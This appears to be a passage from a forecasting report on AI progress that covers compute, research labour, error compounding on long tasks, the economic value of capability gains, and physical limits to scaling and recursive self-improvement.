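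Compute for experiments is harder to rule out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if labour and compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI help. Taking 55% of that gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half.

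Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, too late to explain an acceleration that began in 2025. Doubling every quarter would increase spending 16-fold in a year, about what the rule requires, but the figures show only one quarter of growth and include the cost of serving a rapidly growing number of customers.

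A one-off jump in training compute could also have raised scores without a lasting change in growth. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this happened with Anthropic's Mythos model, which is priced about five times higher, so it may be about five times larger. Such a jump brings future progress forward, and the old rate should then return. gw's account of a delayed scale-up at OpenAI implies the same.

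Even so, the 2025 forecast already looks too slow. Extending the old trend from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives about 10 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours on newer tasks. The rule's main prediction, that time horizons grow more slowly when compute growth slows, remains untested because the projected slowdown in compute hasn't started.

### If AI does the research

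Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. They note that their forecast applies only until such an explosion begins, if one ever does.

The evidence from Anthropic makes this exception more important, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when they include other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson thinks one could still appear.

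In the version of the model that includes labour, the dates also depend on how fast research labour grows. If compute growth slows to 1.3-fold a year now, when the longest horizon is 27 hours, and research labour keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a one-month horizon arrives in early 2033. If AI systems make effective labour grow tenfold a year instead, the date moves to early 2029.

The same equations suggest that AI labour can't fully explain the recent trend. With fourfold growth in compute, research labour would have to grow about 170-fold a year to make horizons double every 3.6 months. Something else, such as reinforcement learning, has probably also raised the horizon gained from each increase in compute.

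Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds the feedback from AI to research directly into the equation for progress:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5

F is a capability index that runs from 0, for an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. φ is research productivity, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Gan sets the time for that rise in F at 18 months, with compute doubling every six months. The cases in the table differ only in how compute grows and whether productivity rises.

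| Compute | Productivity rises tenfold | Productivity stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Adds the starting amount each year | 23 months | 48 months |
| Stays constant | 32 months | 81 months |

With the feedback, a complete halt in compute growth delays the end by 14 months, compared with 51 months without the feedback. The 18 months and the tenfold rise are assumptions, and a slower start would leave more time for a compute slowdown to matter. The feedback alone would not bring forward the +11 and +20 marks, which count raw operations. Reaching those marks sooner would require AI to speed up the construction of chip factories and power plants as well as research.

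## Judging what a gain in capability is worth

A forecaster who knows the size and date of a gain in capability still has to judge what it is worth. Raising a system's accuracy from 50% to 80% may change little for its users, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% may let them hand whole projects over to it. The value depends on how many steps the task has, what happens after a mistake, how much people would pay for a better result, and whether a better result is possible.

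### Long chains of steps

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success, this gives the earlier figures of 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the length of the chain is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% is a much larger gain in percentage points than raising it from 99% to 99.9%, but it lengthens the chain only from one step to three.

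The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* used this reasoning to defend heavy spending on compute. It originally described the success rate as growing exponentially, which nostalgebraist corrected in a comment. For a fixed number of steps, the success rate is only a power of per-step accuracy, while the length of the longest feasible task grows faster than linearly. On a 100-step task, accuracies of 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% give success rates of 37%, 90% and 99%, leaving almost nothing to gain. The argument therefore supports further spending only if there are always longer tasks worth doing.

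### An experiment on execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested how long models can keep going when they already have the plan and all the facts. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

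The main test used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without intermediate reasoning. Every model except the smallest in each family was almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, a difference that would not have shown up in a one-step test.

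Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which violates the formula's assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues investigated this by planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was below its starting level, though models with over 200 billion parameters lost very little. Accuracy fell further with more planted errors, and larger models were no more resistant. A model's own earlier errors therefore raise its later error rate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

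A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, these results correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps and one in 1,900, so on a one-step test the two models would get nearly the same score, 99.99% and 99.95%. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, though, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

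### Where independence fails

Errors also cluster in realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, with step-by-step labels for software engineering and computer use. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

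Because errors cluster, an average error rate makes runs of correct steps look shorter than they are. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was correct, 4.8% of all software steps would be wrong. Putting that average into the formula gives an even chance of completing 14 steps without an error. But the chance of an error after a correct step is only 3%, so the true figure is 23 steps.

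The labels don't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task produces more errors throughout. The same problem affects attempts to infer error rates from time horizons. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, which would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. METR measured shorter 80% horizons than that. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the horizon curve can't establish this.

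Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 0.1% risk. Runs fail at an average rate of 4% a step over the first ten steps but only 0.4% a step over the next 90, because most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. The risk seems to fall as a run goes on, even though it is constant within each task.

Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Success on short tasks can therefore overstate how well a model will handle the same steps as part of a long task.

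### Catching and repairing errors

If a system catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of fatal errors falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). Repairing 90% of errors therefore lengthens the chain of steps the system can complete as much as making a tenth as many errors would. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps, which would lengthen the chain by a factor of about 1.2.

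Recovery from mistakes depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, but the rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Software agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, but failing tests exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but still couldn't fix them. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, also found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them.

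Voting can catch errors when each step has a definite answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed them all without an error. For each move, it made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini until one answer was three votes ahead.

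If there is only one likely wrong answer, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If a model answers each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and is sampled until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong answer at that step is about one in a billion. The lead needed to keep the whole task reliable grows as the logarithm of the number of steps s, so total compute grows as s ln s.

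Voting also makes a gain in accuracy worth less. For a 95% chance of finishing a million steps, a model that is right on 99% of steps needs the winning answer to lead by four votes, and one that is right on 99.9% needs a lead of three. The second model could complete chains ten times as long without voting, but with voting it saves only about a quarter of the calls. However, the method requires a known strategy and mostly independent errors. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that went wrong both times. In open-ended work, a model may make the same mistake every time, and voting would then often confirm it.

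### The economic argument

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources, but that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

An ordinary exponential is enough to show how this works. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute C adds k points of capability, and each point multiplies value by m. A tenfold increase in compute then multiplies value by m^k, which makes value V a power of compute:

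V ∝ C^α, where α = k log₁₀ m

Value grows in proportion to compute if α is 1, and faster than compute if α is above 1. If α is below 1, additional compute beyond some point costs more than the value it adds. If today's value is R times today's cost and the price of compute is fixed, that point is (αR)^(1/(1−α)) times today's compute.

| Exponent α | Orders of magnitude until spending stops paying, if R = 10 | If R = 100 |
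|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 or more | Never | Never |

With R = 100, raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the stopping point up by ten orders of magnitude of compute. A tenfold fall in the price of compute also moves it up, by 1/(1 − α) orders of magnitude, or two if α is 0.5.

### The assumed value curve

The conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumed value curve. Capability drops out of the final equation and its scale is arbitrary, so calling value exponential in intelligence means little until someone measures α, the exponent in V ∝ C^α. Altman offered no measurement. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, by just a tourist, arrives at V ∝ C, or α = 1, but calls this only a toy equation.

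That post relies on thresholds instead. An almost-safe self-driving car is a liability, and a trading model slightly below break-even loses money, so a small gain in capability can release a lot of value at once. This explains single tasks well, but thresholds alone don't make total value exponential in capability. If they were evenly spaced along the capability scale and each released $1 billion, total value would rise linearly with capability, and so only logarithmically with compute. For total value to follow a power law in compute, higher thresholds would have to release exponentially more value.

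Revenue gives a rough estimate of α, which depends on how much of the revenue growth is attributed to compute. If OpenAI's compute and revenue both triple each year, α seems to be 1. But a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points on Epoch AI's index, so tripling it adds only about 4, while the best models have gained about 14 a year. If revenue depends on the index alone, it rises 8% per point, and the 4 points from compute imply an α of about 0.3. Revenue also depends on prices and the number of customers, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

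*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that revenue may also be a small share of the value AI creates. More compute could then benefit society by more than it costs, even if the company that pays for it loses money.

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) derives a similar condition from an economic model of AI and energy. A developer pushes for the highest capability if customers' willingness to pay grows at least as fast as the energy required. Gui and Dai think this may be true near today's frontier, but expect returns to flatten as the main uses saturate.

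*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured part of a value curve directly. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time by 6.3%, so speed grew as about the 0.03 power of compute. At that rate, increasing compute by 20 orders of magnitude would make people less than four times as fast.

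Spending a lot on compute can be worthwhile even with a small exponent if the gain applies to something valuable enough. Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. Suppose the time savings apply to $1 trillion of wages a year.

| Cost of the run | Extra wages saved each year |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | $63 billion |
| $50 billion | $59 billion |
| $500 billion | $55 billion |

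The first run pays for itself in a month, and the last takes nine years.

Merali also found that models working alone produced better work as compute increased, while people using them produced work of about the same quality whichever model generation they used. The measured exponent therefore partly reflects how people work with a chatbot. It doesn't cover tasks that users could hand over completely, which are the tasks the many-step argument is about.

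### When the task sets the ceiling

Some tasks have a limit on how good a result can be, such as perfect play in chess. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors always doubled every two days, measurements ten times as precise would extend a forecast by 6.6 days, and so would the next tenfold improvement. But in the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast range approaches a limit, traditionally put at about two weeks.

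Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained an AI model whose forecasts were skilful for 9.1 days. The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is uncertain. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), adjusting the starting conditions of past forecasts made them skilful for at least 33 days. Nobody could make those adjustments in real time, since they depend on knowing the later weather. The result may also reflect how AI models behave more than how the atmosphere does, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models usually lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that sets the limit.

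Estimates of a ceiling can be badly wrong when they assume a particular method. By one older estimate, forecasting the weather from past data would take 10^30 years of records, but current AI models do it with about 40 years.

Missing data sets a firmer limit. Suppose two diseases produce identical symptoms and test results, and 70% of patients with those results have the first. However much compute a model uses, it can't correctly diagnose more than 70% of these patients on average. A new test that distinguishes the diseases could raise that limit to 100%, even with a simple model.

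Slow experiments limit speed rather than accuracy. If a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of them are clinical trials, doing the other work instantly would make development only 1.25 times as fast. Better predictions could still help by reducing the number of trials. If they raised a candidate drug's chance of success from 10% to 20%, a company would need half as many trials for each drug that works.

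AI already does other tasks well enough that further improvement is worth little. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 invoices a month with a 1% error rate, and each error costs $5 to fix. Reducing errors tenfold would save $450 a month. If errors fell with compute as reducible loss does, that reduction would take 5.6 orders of magnitude more compute, which would not be worth buying for that saving. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues more generally that very high accuracy can require so much compute that leaving part of the work to people is cheaper.

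### Choosing a value curve for a task

A forecaster should start with a payoff measured outside the test, such as money, working hours or lives saved, and decide whose payoff it is. The forecaster should then find out how much harm a single error does, because that usually determines the shape of the curve relating payoff to capability.

| Kind of task | What value follows | Where it levels off |
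|---|---|---|
| Many short, separate answers | Share of answers that are correct | When errors are cheap to fix |
| A long chain with no repairs | Length of chain, ln s / ln p | When no longer task is worth doing |
| A long chain with a reliable check at each step | Savings on retries and checks | When retries are rare |
| A task with a minimum standard | A jump at the threshold | Just above the threshold |
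| A contest with one prize | Lead over the best rival | At perfect play, if it exists |
| Forecasting or diagnosis | Accuracy of the prediction | At the limit set by chaos or missing data |

The forecaster then looks for a ceiling and asks whether new measurements or experiments could raise it. Finally, the forecaster needs data for the curve from at least two levels of compute, collected during normal use of the system. There is no justification for extending the curve past the ceiling or to a different kind of task.

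Applying one curve to every task can make the predicted gain too high or too low. For example, three tasks might have equal value today and outputs that grow as compute to the power 0, 0.3 and 1. Using the average exponent of 0.43 for all of them predicts a 20-fold gain from three more orders of magnitude of compute. If the tasks are separate products and prices hold, their total value rises about 340-fold, nearly all of it from the third. If they are equally long stages of one project, and each speeds up by the same factor as its output grows, the project finishes only 2.7 times as fast because the first stage does not speed up.

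## Deciding whether physical limits matter

People who agree that returns to compute diminish disagree about whether physical limits matter. Some think the limits are irrelevant because returns will fade or money will run out long before anyone gets near them. Others think the limits matter but are far away, so progress toward them will be slow but large in total. One can also argue that diminishing returns make the limits more important, because if each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by the same amount, 11 more orders of magnitude would allow only 11 more such gains.

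### The headroom marks on three scales

Constantin cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train leading models grew by about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023. The table compares the headroom marks with that growth and shows them on a bounded score, on loss and on an unbounded scale.

| | Today | +3 | +11 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude, as a multiple of the growth from 2012 to 2023 | – | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
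| Bounded score: percent correct | 90 | 97 | 99.9 | 99.997 |
| Loss above the irreducible floor | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Unbounded scale: points gained on Epoch AI's index | 0 | 28 | 101 | 184 |

The first row divides 3, 11 and 20 by eight. The other rows are calculated from formulas that are conjecture at +11 and +20. The row for percent correct assumes that the system starts with a 10% error rate and that its errors shrink as reducible loss does, with the corrected exponent of 0.178. The loss formula and the index slope both come from models trained with far less compute than today's largest, so even the loss given for today is an extrapolation.

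Between +11 and +20, the bounded score rises by about a tenth of a point and the index rises by 83 points, so the choice of scale alone can make the distant limits look irrelevant or important.

### The case that scaling stops early

Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) makes the bluntest case for an early stop. Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, starts from the fact that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors make the multiplication faster, but a larger memory sits further from the processor and takes longer to reach, so fetching the numbers ends up taking most of the time.

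Dettmers thinks that GPUs, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit arithmetic. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could make steady progress at roughly steady cost. Now the cost has to grow exponentially to sustain that progress. Dettmers thinks this leaves one or perhaps two more years of scaling.

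However, budgets were already growing exponentially. If chips delivered 30% more operations per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, they account for only 1.3 of the eight orders of magnitude by which compute grew between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest must have come from larger budgets, longer runs and lower precision. This weakens Dettmers's account of the past but supports the warning about the future. To add another eight orders of magnitude in eleven years with the same rate of chip improvement, a developer would have to spend 5.6 million times as much on a run. If spending started at $500 million, the last run would cost $2,800 trillion, more than twenty times the world's yearly output.

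Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within a week that leading training runs often achieved only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often less than 10% (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Developers had also barely begun to train with 4-bit arithmetic, and the models of the time had been trained on older chips.

These are good reasons to doubt that scaling would end in a year or two, but they matter little at the distant marks. Going from 20% of peak speed to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic might double that. Together that is a tenfold gain, roughly what Fu promises.

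Dettmers and Fu debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), with Dettmers again stressing memory and Fu unused performance. Forecasts based on memory limits have a mixed record. In one 2023 scenario, Constantin calculated that slow memory would limit growth in training compute to threefold by 2030. By July 2025, Grok 4 had used 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Constantin had also listed workarounds, such as fetching data from memory less often, so the scenario was a warning rather than a firm prediction.

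Dettmers's deadline isn't until December 2027, but the results so far in 2026 are evidence against the essay's suggestion that progress was reaching a plateau, since the longest time horizons rose from a few hours to 27 hours. They are less clear evidence against the claim about scaling, because much of that progress seems to have come from better methods. Dettmers had warned that expensive hardware would become a liability if research produced larger gains than scale.

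Even if chips have no problems, money could also run out if the value of a better model grows too slowly to pay for the next one. Ord's essay for Forethought describes how developers might avoid this, with each generation of models earning enough to fund the next until power, chip production or data stops the process. The potential payoff, which Ord says could include replacing more than half of all human labour, is large enough to justify enormous costs. Whether revenue will keep up depends on the value exponent α, and existing estimates of α are too uncertain to predict where spending would stop.

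### When improvements get harder to find

AI systems might escape these limits by improving themselves, but diminishing returns are the main objection to that too. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this an "intelligence fizzle", although he argues for the opposite outcome. In this scenario, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back log w. In base 10, a million units return six. Adding those six to the original million raises the return only to 6.000003, so progress stops before physical limits matter.

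Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a milder version, in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a total of only 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but doubts that they set in so early. He argues that the relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a computer instead of nothing important. Even a limited gain in intelligence could have large effects if AI also became much faster.

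Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that Turing is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also shows what skill at designing machines can achieve, which isn't the same as intelligence. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. A single slow component can also hold back the whole process.

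Progress can speed up even as discoveries get harder, because better AI also does more research. Suppose each doubling of AI's research speed takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Since each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, the next one takes three quarters as long. If the first takes a year, all the doublings fit into four years, unless some other limit intervenes. If each doubling needs three times as much research instead, it takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes 38 years. The fishing argument is decisive only if difficulty grows fast enough, and Thorstad's examples from drugs and farming don't measure how fast it grows in AI.

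Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains on performance measures, and asks defenders of rapid growth for a measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizons, published a year later, do rise exponentially. They meet the challenge as stated, but hours of human work are not obviously units of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first.

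*Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis partly by separating a strong version from a weak one, which it argues is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If that is right, total growth could still be large even if it doesn't accelerate for long.

### Slow progress with a large total

Thorstad's history of computer chips is an example of diminishing returns adding up to a large gain. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and the industry made up for it with far more money and researchers. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a gain of 7.5 orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this unsustainable and uses the history to argue that growth will slow, but the gain came despite decades of diminishing returns.

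AI could follow the same pattern. If spending levels off and compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, then at 9 index points per tenfold increase, the best models would gain about one point a year, compared with 14 now. A year of progress would be hard to notice. But over the 97 years it would take to reach +11, the gains would add up to nearly three times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

Someone would have to keep buying compute for a century, which is a problem because the last of the eleven tenfold increases takes 90% of all the compute and gives one eleventh of the gain. At today's prices, a single run after all eleven increases would cost about $5 × 10^19, or several hundred thousand years of world output. To bring that down to $1 trillion, the price of compute would have to fall 50-million-fold, which takes 68 years if compute per dollar grows 30% a year. Chips near Landauer's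 limit would be only about three million times as energy-efficient as today's, so the economy would probably have to become much richer as well. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI.

### A small number of remaining steps

If returns were linear, eleven more orders of magnitude of compute would make AI a hundred billion times more capable, and hardly anyone would need to ask where the limit was. With logarithmic returns, the same headroom allows eleven equal gains in capability, one for each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases tenfold every 17 months and would use up the headroom in 16 years, so the limits would matter within the careers of people who already work on AI.

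Davidson and colleagues come closest to this argument, because they use the distance to the limits to estimate how far an intelligence explosion could go. Their figures are in effective compute, which includes software.

| What AI improves | Orders of magnitude of effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | 13 |
| Software and chip design | 19 |
| Software, chip design and chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 24 |
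| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 33 |

They also warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before these limits.

The growth from 2012 to 2023 gives some idea of how large these increases are. Compute grew by eight orders of magnitude as AI advanced from AlexNet, a program that sorted photographs into categories, to GPT-4. Algorithms were improving too. Ord's essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that they cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, which adds 5.2 orders of magnitude over eleven years and brings the total to about 13. Compared with that total, +11 without better software is only 0.8 of a repeat of the 2012–2023 growth, and +20 is 1.5 repeats. Davidson and colleagues' totals of 24 and 33 come to 1.8 and 2.5 repeats. The threefold figure comes from recent language models, so applying it as far back as 2012 is rough.

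Few steps remain, as the argument claims, but they can still have very large effects. A repeat of 2012 to 2023 starting from today's models might matter far more than the original did. Logarithmic returns also make the exact position of the limit less important. Moving it from +11 to +12 would take ten times the resources and add 9% to the total gain. A forecaster who accepts this argument should therefore care much more about whether growth continues to roughly +10 than about the precise physics of the last tenfold increase.

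### The order in which constraints bind

| Constraint | Where it starts to bind a single run |
|---|---|
| Supply of good text | Around today's scale |
| Money | +2 to +3 |
| Electric power at one site | About +2.5 |
| Efficiency of conventional chips | +6.5 to +7.5 |
| Energy on Earth | +10 to +15 |
| The Sun's energy | +20 to +25 |

A shortage of text makes extra compute less useful but doesn't stop compute from growing. In *Will scaling work*, an older essay written as a debate, a skeptic says developers need 100,000 times more data than they have. Under the corrected loss formula, a training run would need 100,000 times today's ideal amount of text once compute had grown by about 10 orders of magnitude. But the shortage begins much earlier, and no one knows how much of it other kinds of data can make up for.

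The money row uses today's prices. A run at +2 would cost about $50 billion, as much as OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026, and a run at +3 would cost $500 billion. If chips were cheaper, the same amounts would buy runs larger than +2 and +3.

The power row comes from Epoch AI's estimate for a 5-gigawatt campus in 2030. The power a run needs depends heavily on chip efficiency. On H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, a 100-day run at +3 would need about 290 million chips. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* cites an estimate of roughly 1,400 watts for each H100, including cooling, networking and storage, which is twice what the chip itself draws. The run would therefore need about 400 gigawatts, almost four times the average power forecast for all the world's data centres in 2030. Chips 200 times as efficient, as Ho and colleagues expect from conventional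 designs, would cut this to 2 gigawatts.

The last three rows show physical limits. At their 16-bit efficiency limit, conventional chips could reach +6.5 in a year with a tenth of the world's present electricity, or +7.5 with all of it. Going further would require more energy or a different kind of chip. The ranges for the Earth and the Sun assume that one run gets 1% of the energy for a year. The lower end of each range assumes conventional chips at their limit, and the upper end assumes chips near Landauer's limit. Reversible computing could raise both upper ends.

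A forecast of the next ten years depends on the money, power and data rows and barely on the physical rows, even for someone who thinks the physical limits will eventually decide how capable AI becomes.

### If the curve bends

The conclusions so far about the distant marks assume that the curve keeps its form far outside the range of the data. A slight bend would change them. Suppose the first tenfold increase in compute adds 9.2 index points, and each later one adds slightly less than the one before.

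| Each tenfold increase adds | Total at +3 | Total at +11 | Total at +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 28 | 101 | 184 |
| 5% less than the last | 26 | 79 | 118 |
| 20% less than the last | 22 | 42 | 45 |

With a 20% decline, capturing the Sun's energy adds only about three points to what AI could already achieve with the Earth's, so those who call the distant limits irrelevant are right in that case. With no decline, it adds 83 points. But all three totals at +3 fall within the 20 to 33 points consistent with the Llama models, so developers could spend several more years and hundreds of billions of dollars on compute without learning which row applies.

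The evidence doesn't strongly favour any one row. The noisy scores of the Llama 3.1 family suggest a decline even faster than 20%, while algorithms that help more at larger scales would counteract the decline. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law for loss to fail soon after the eight orders of magnitude it fitted, so a long straight line is some evidence that a trend will continue for the next few orders of magnitude, but very little for the next twenty.

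### If a new method changes the exponent

The other weak premise is that nobody will find a way of learning with better returns to scale. Most estimates treat a better algorithm as a change in the constant, which is equivalent to the same number of orders of magnitude of extra compute at every scale, but the benefit of a better exponent grows as compute increases. If a new method doubled the exponent in the loss formula, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce loss as much as two do now, and +11 orders of magnitude would reduce it as much as +22 would under the current exponent.

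Ord thinks the human mind shows that much more efficient learning is possible, since people reach general intelligence without reading the internet. A person who hears 30,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 220 million words, roughly 1/200,000 of the 50 trillion tokens that are optimal under the loss formula for a training run of today's size. Ord expects a sudden jump in capability if someone discovers a method with much stronger returns to scale, because the industry could immediately run it in data centres already built for a worse method.

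Davidson and colleagues estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of today's largest training runs. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's efficiency, because evolution had already shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years and language models know far more facts than any person. Even so, they don't regard the brain as the limit, because people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution searched blindly under tight biological constraints. But the brain is only one data point, and estimating an exponent requires at least two, so the thousandfold advantage could come entirely from a better constant.

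Yudkowsky argues that large gains in intelligence didn't need exponentially more evolution, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this version of the argument is extremely oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about the effect of adding compute to a fixed design, because evolution was changing the brain's design as well as its size.

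Dettmers argues the reverse on both counts. He thinks human brains have reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough nutrients to feed both her own brain and her fetus's if they were larger. He also thinks the Transformer is close to the physical optimum, so new designs can add little. But the nutrient limit applies to human bodies, not data centres. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The Transformer itself is a recent counterexample to the claim that new designs can add little. In the experiment that Epoch AI cites, its advantage over an older design grew with scale. If that pattern continued, each tenfold increase in compute with the Transformer would be worth at least 1.4 tenfold increases with the older design. This is direct evidence, though only from tiny runs, that exponents can differ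 between designs.

A method with a better exponent might also be hard to recognise, because developers test new ideas in small runs. Suppose a new method has twice the exponent of the current one but needs 100 times as much compute to match what the current one achieves with 10^24 FLOP. The two methods would perform equally well at 10^28 FLOP, about ten times today's largest run, and the new method would look worse in every smaller test. At +11, or 10^38 FLOP, the current method would need 10^48 FLOP to match the new one, which is beyond the +20 mark.
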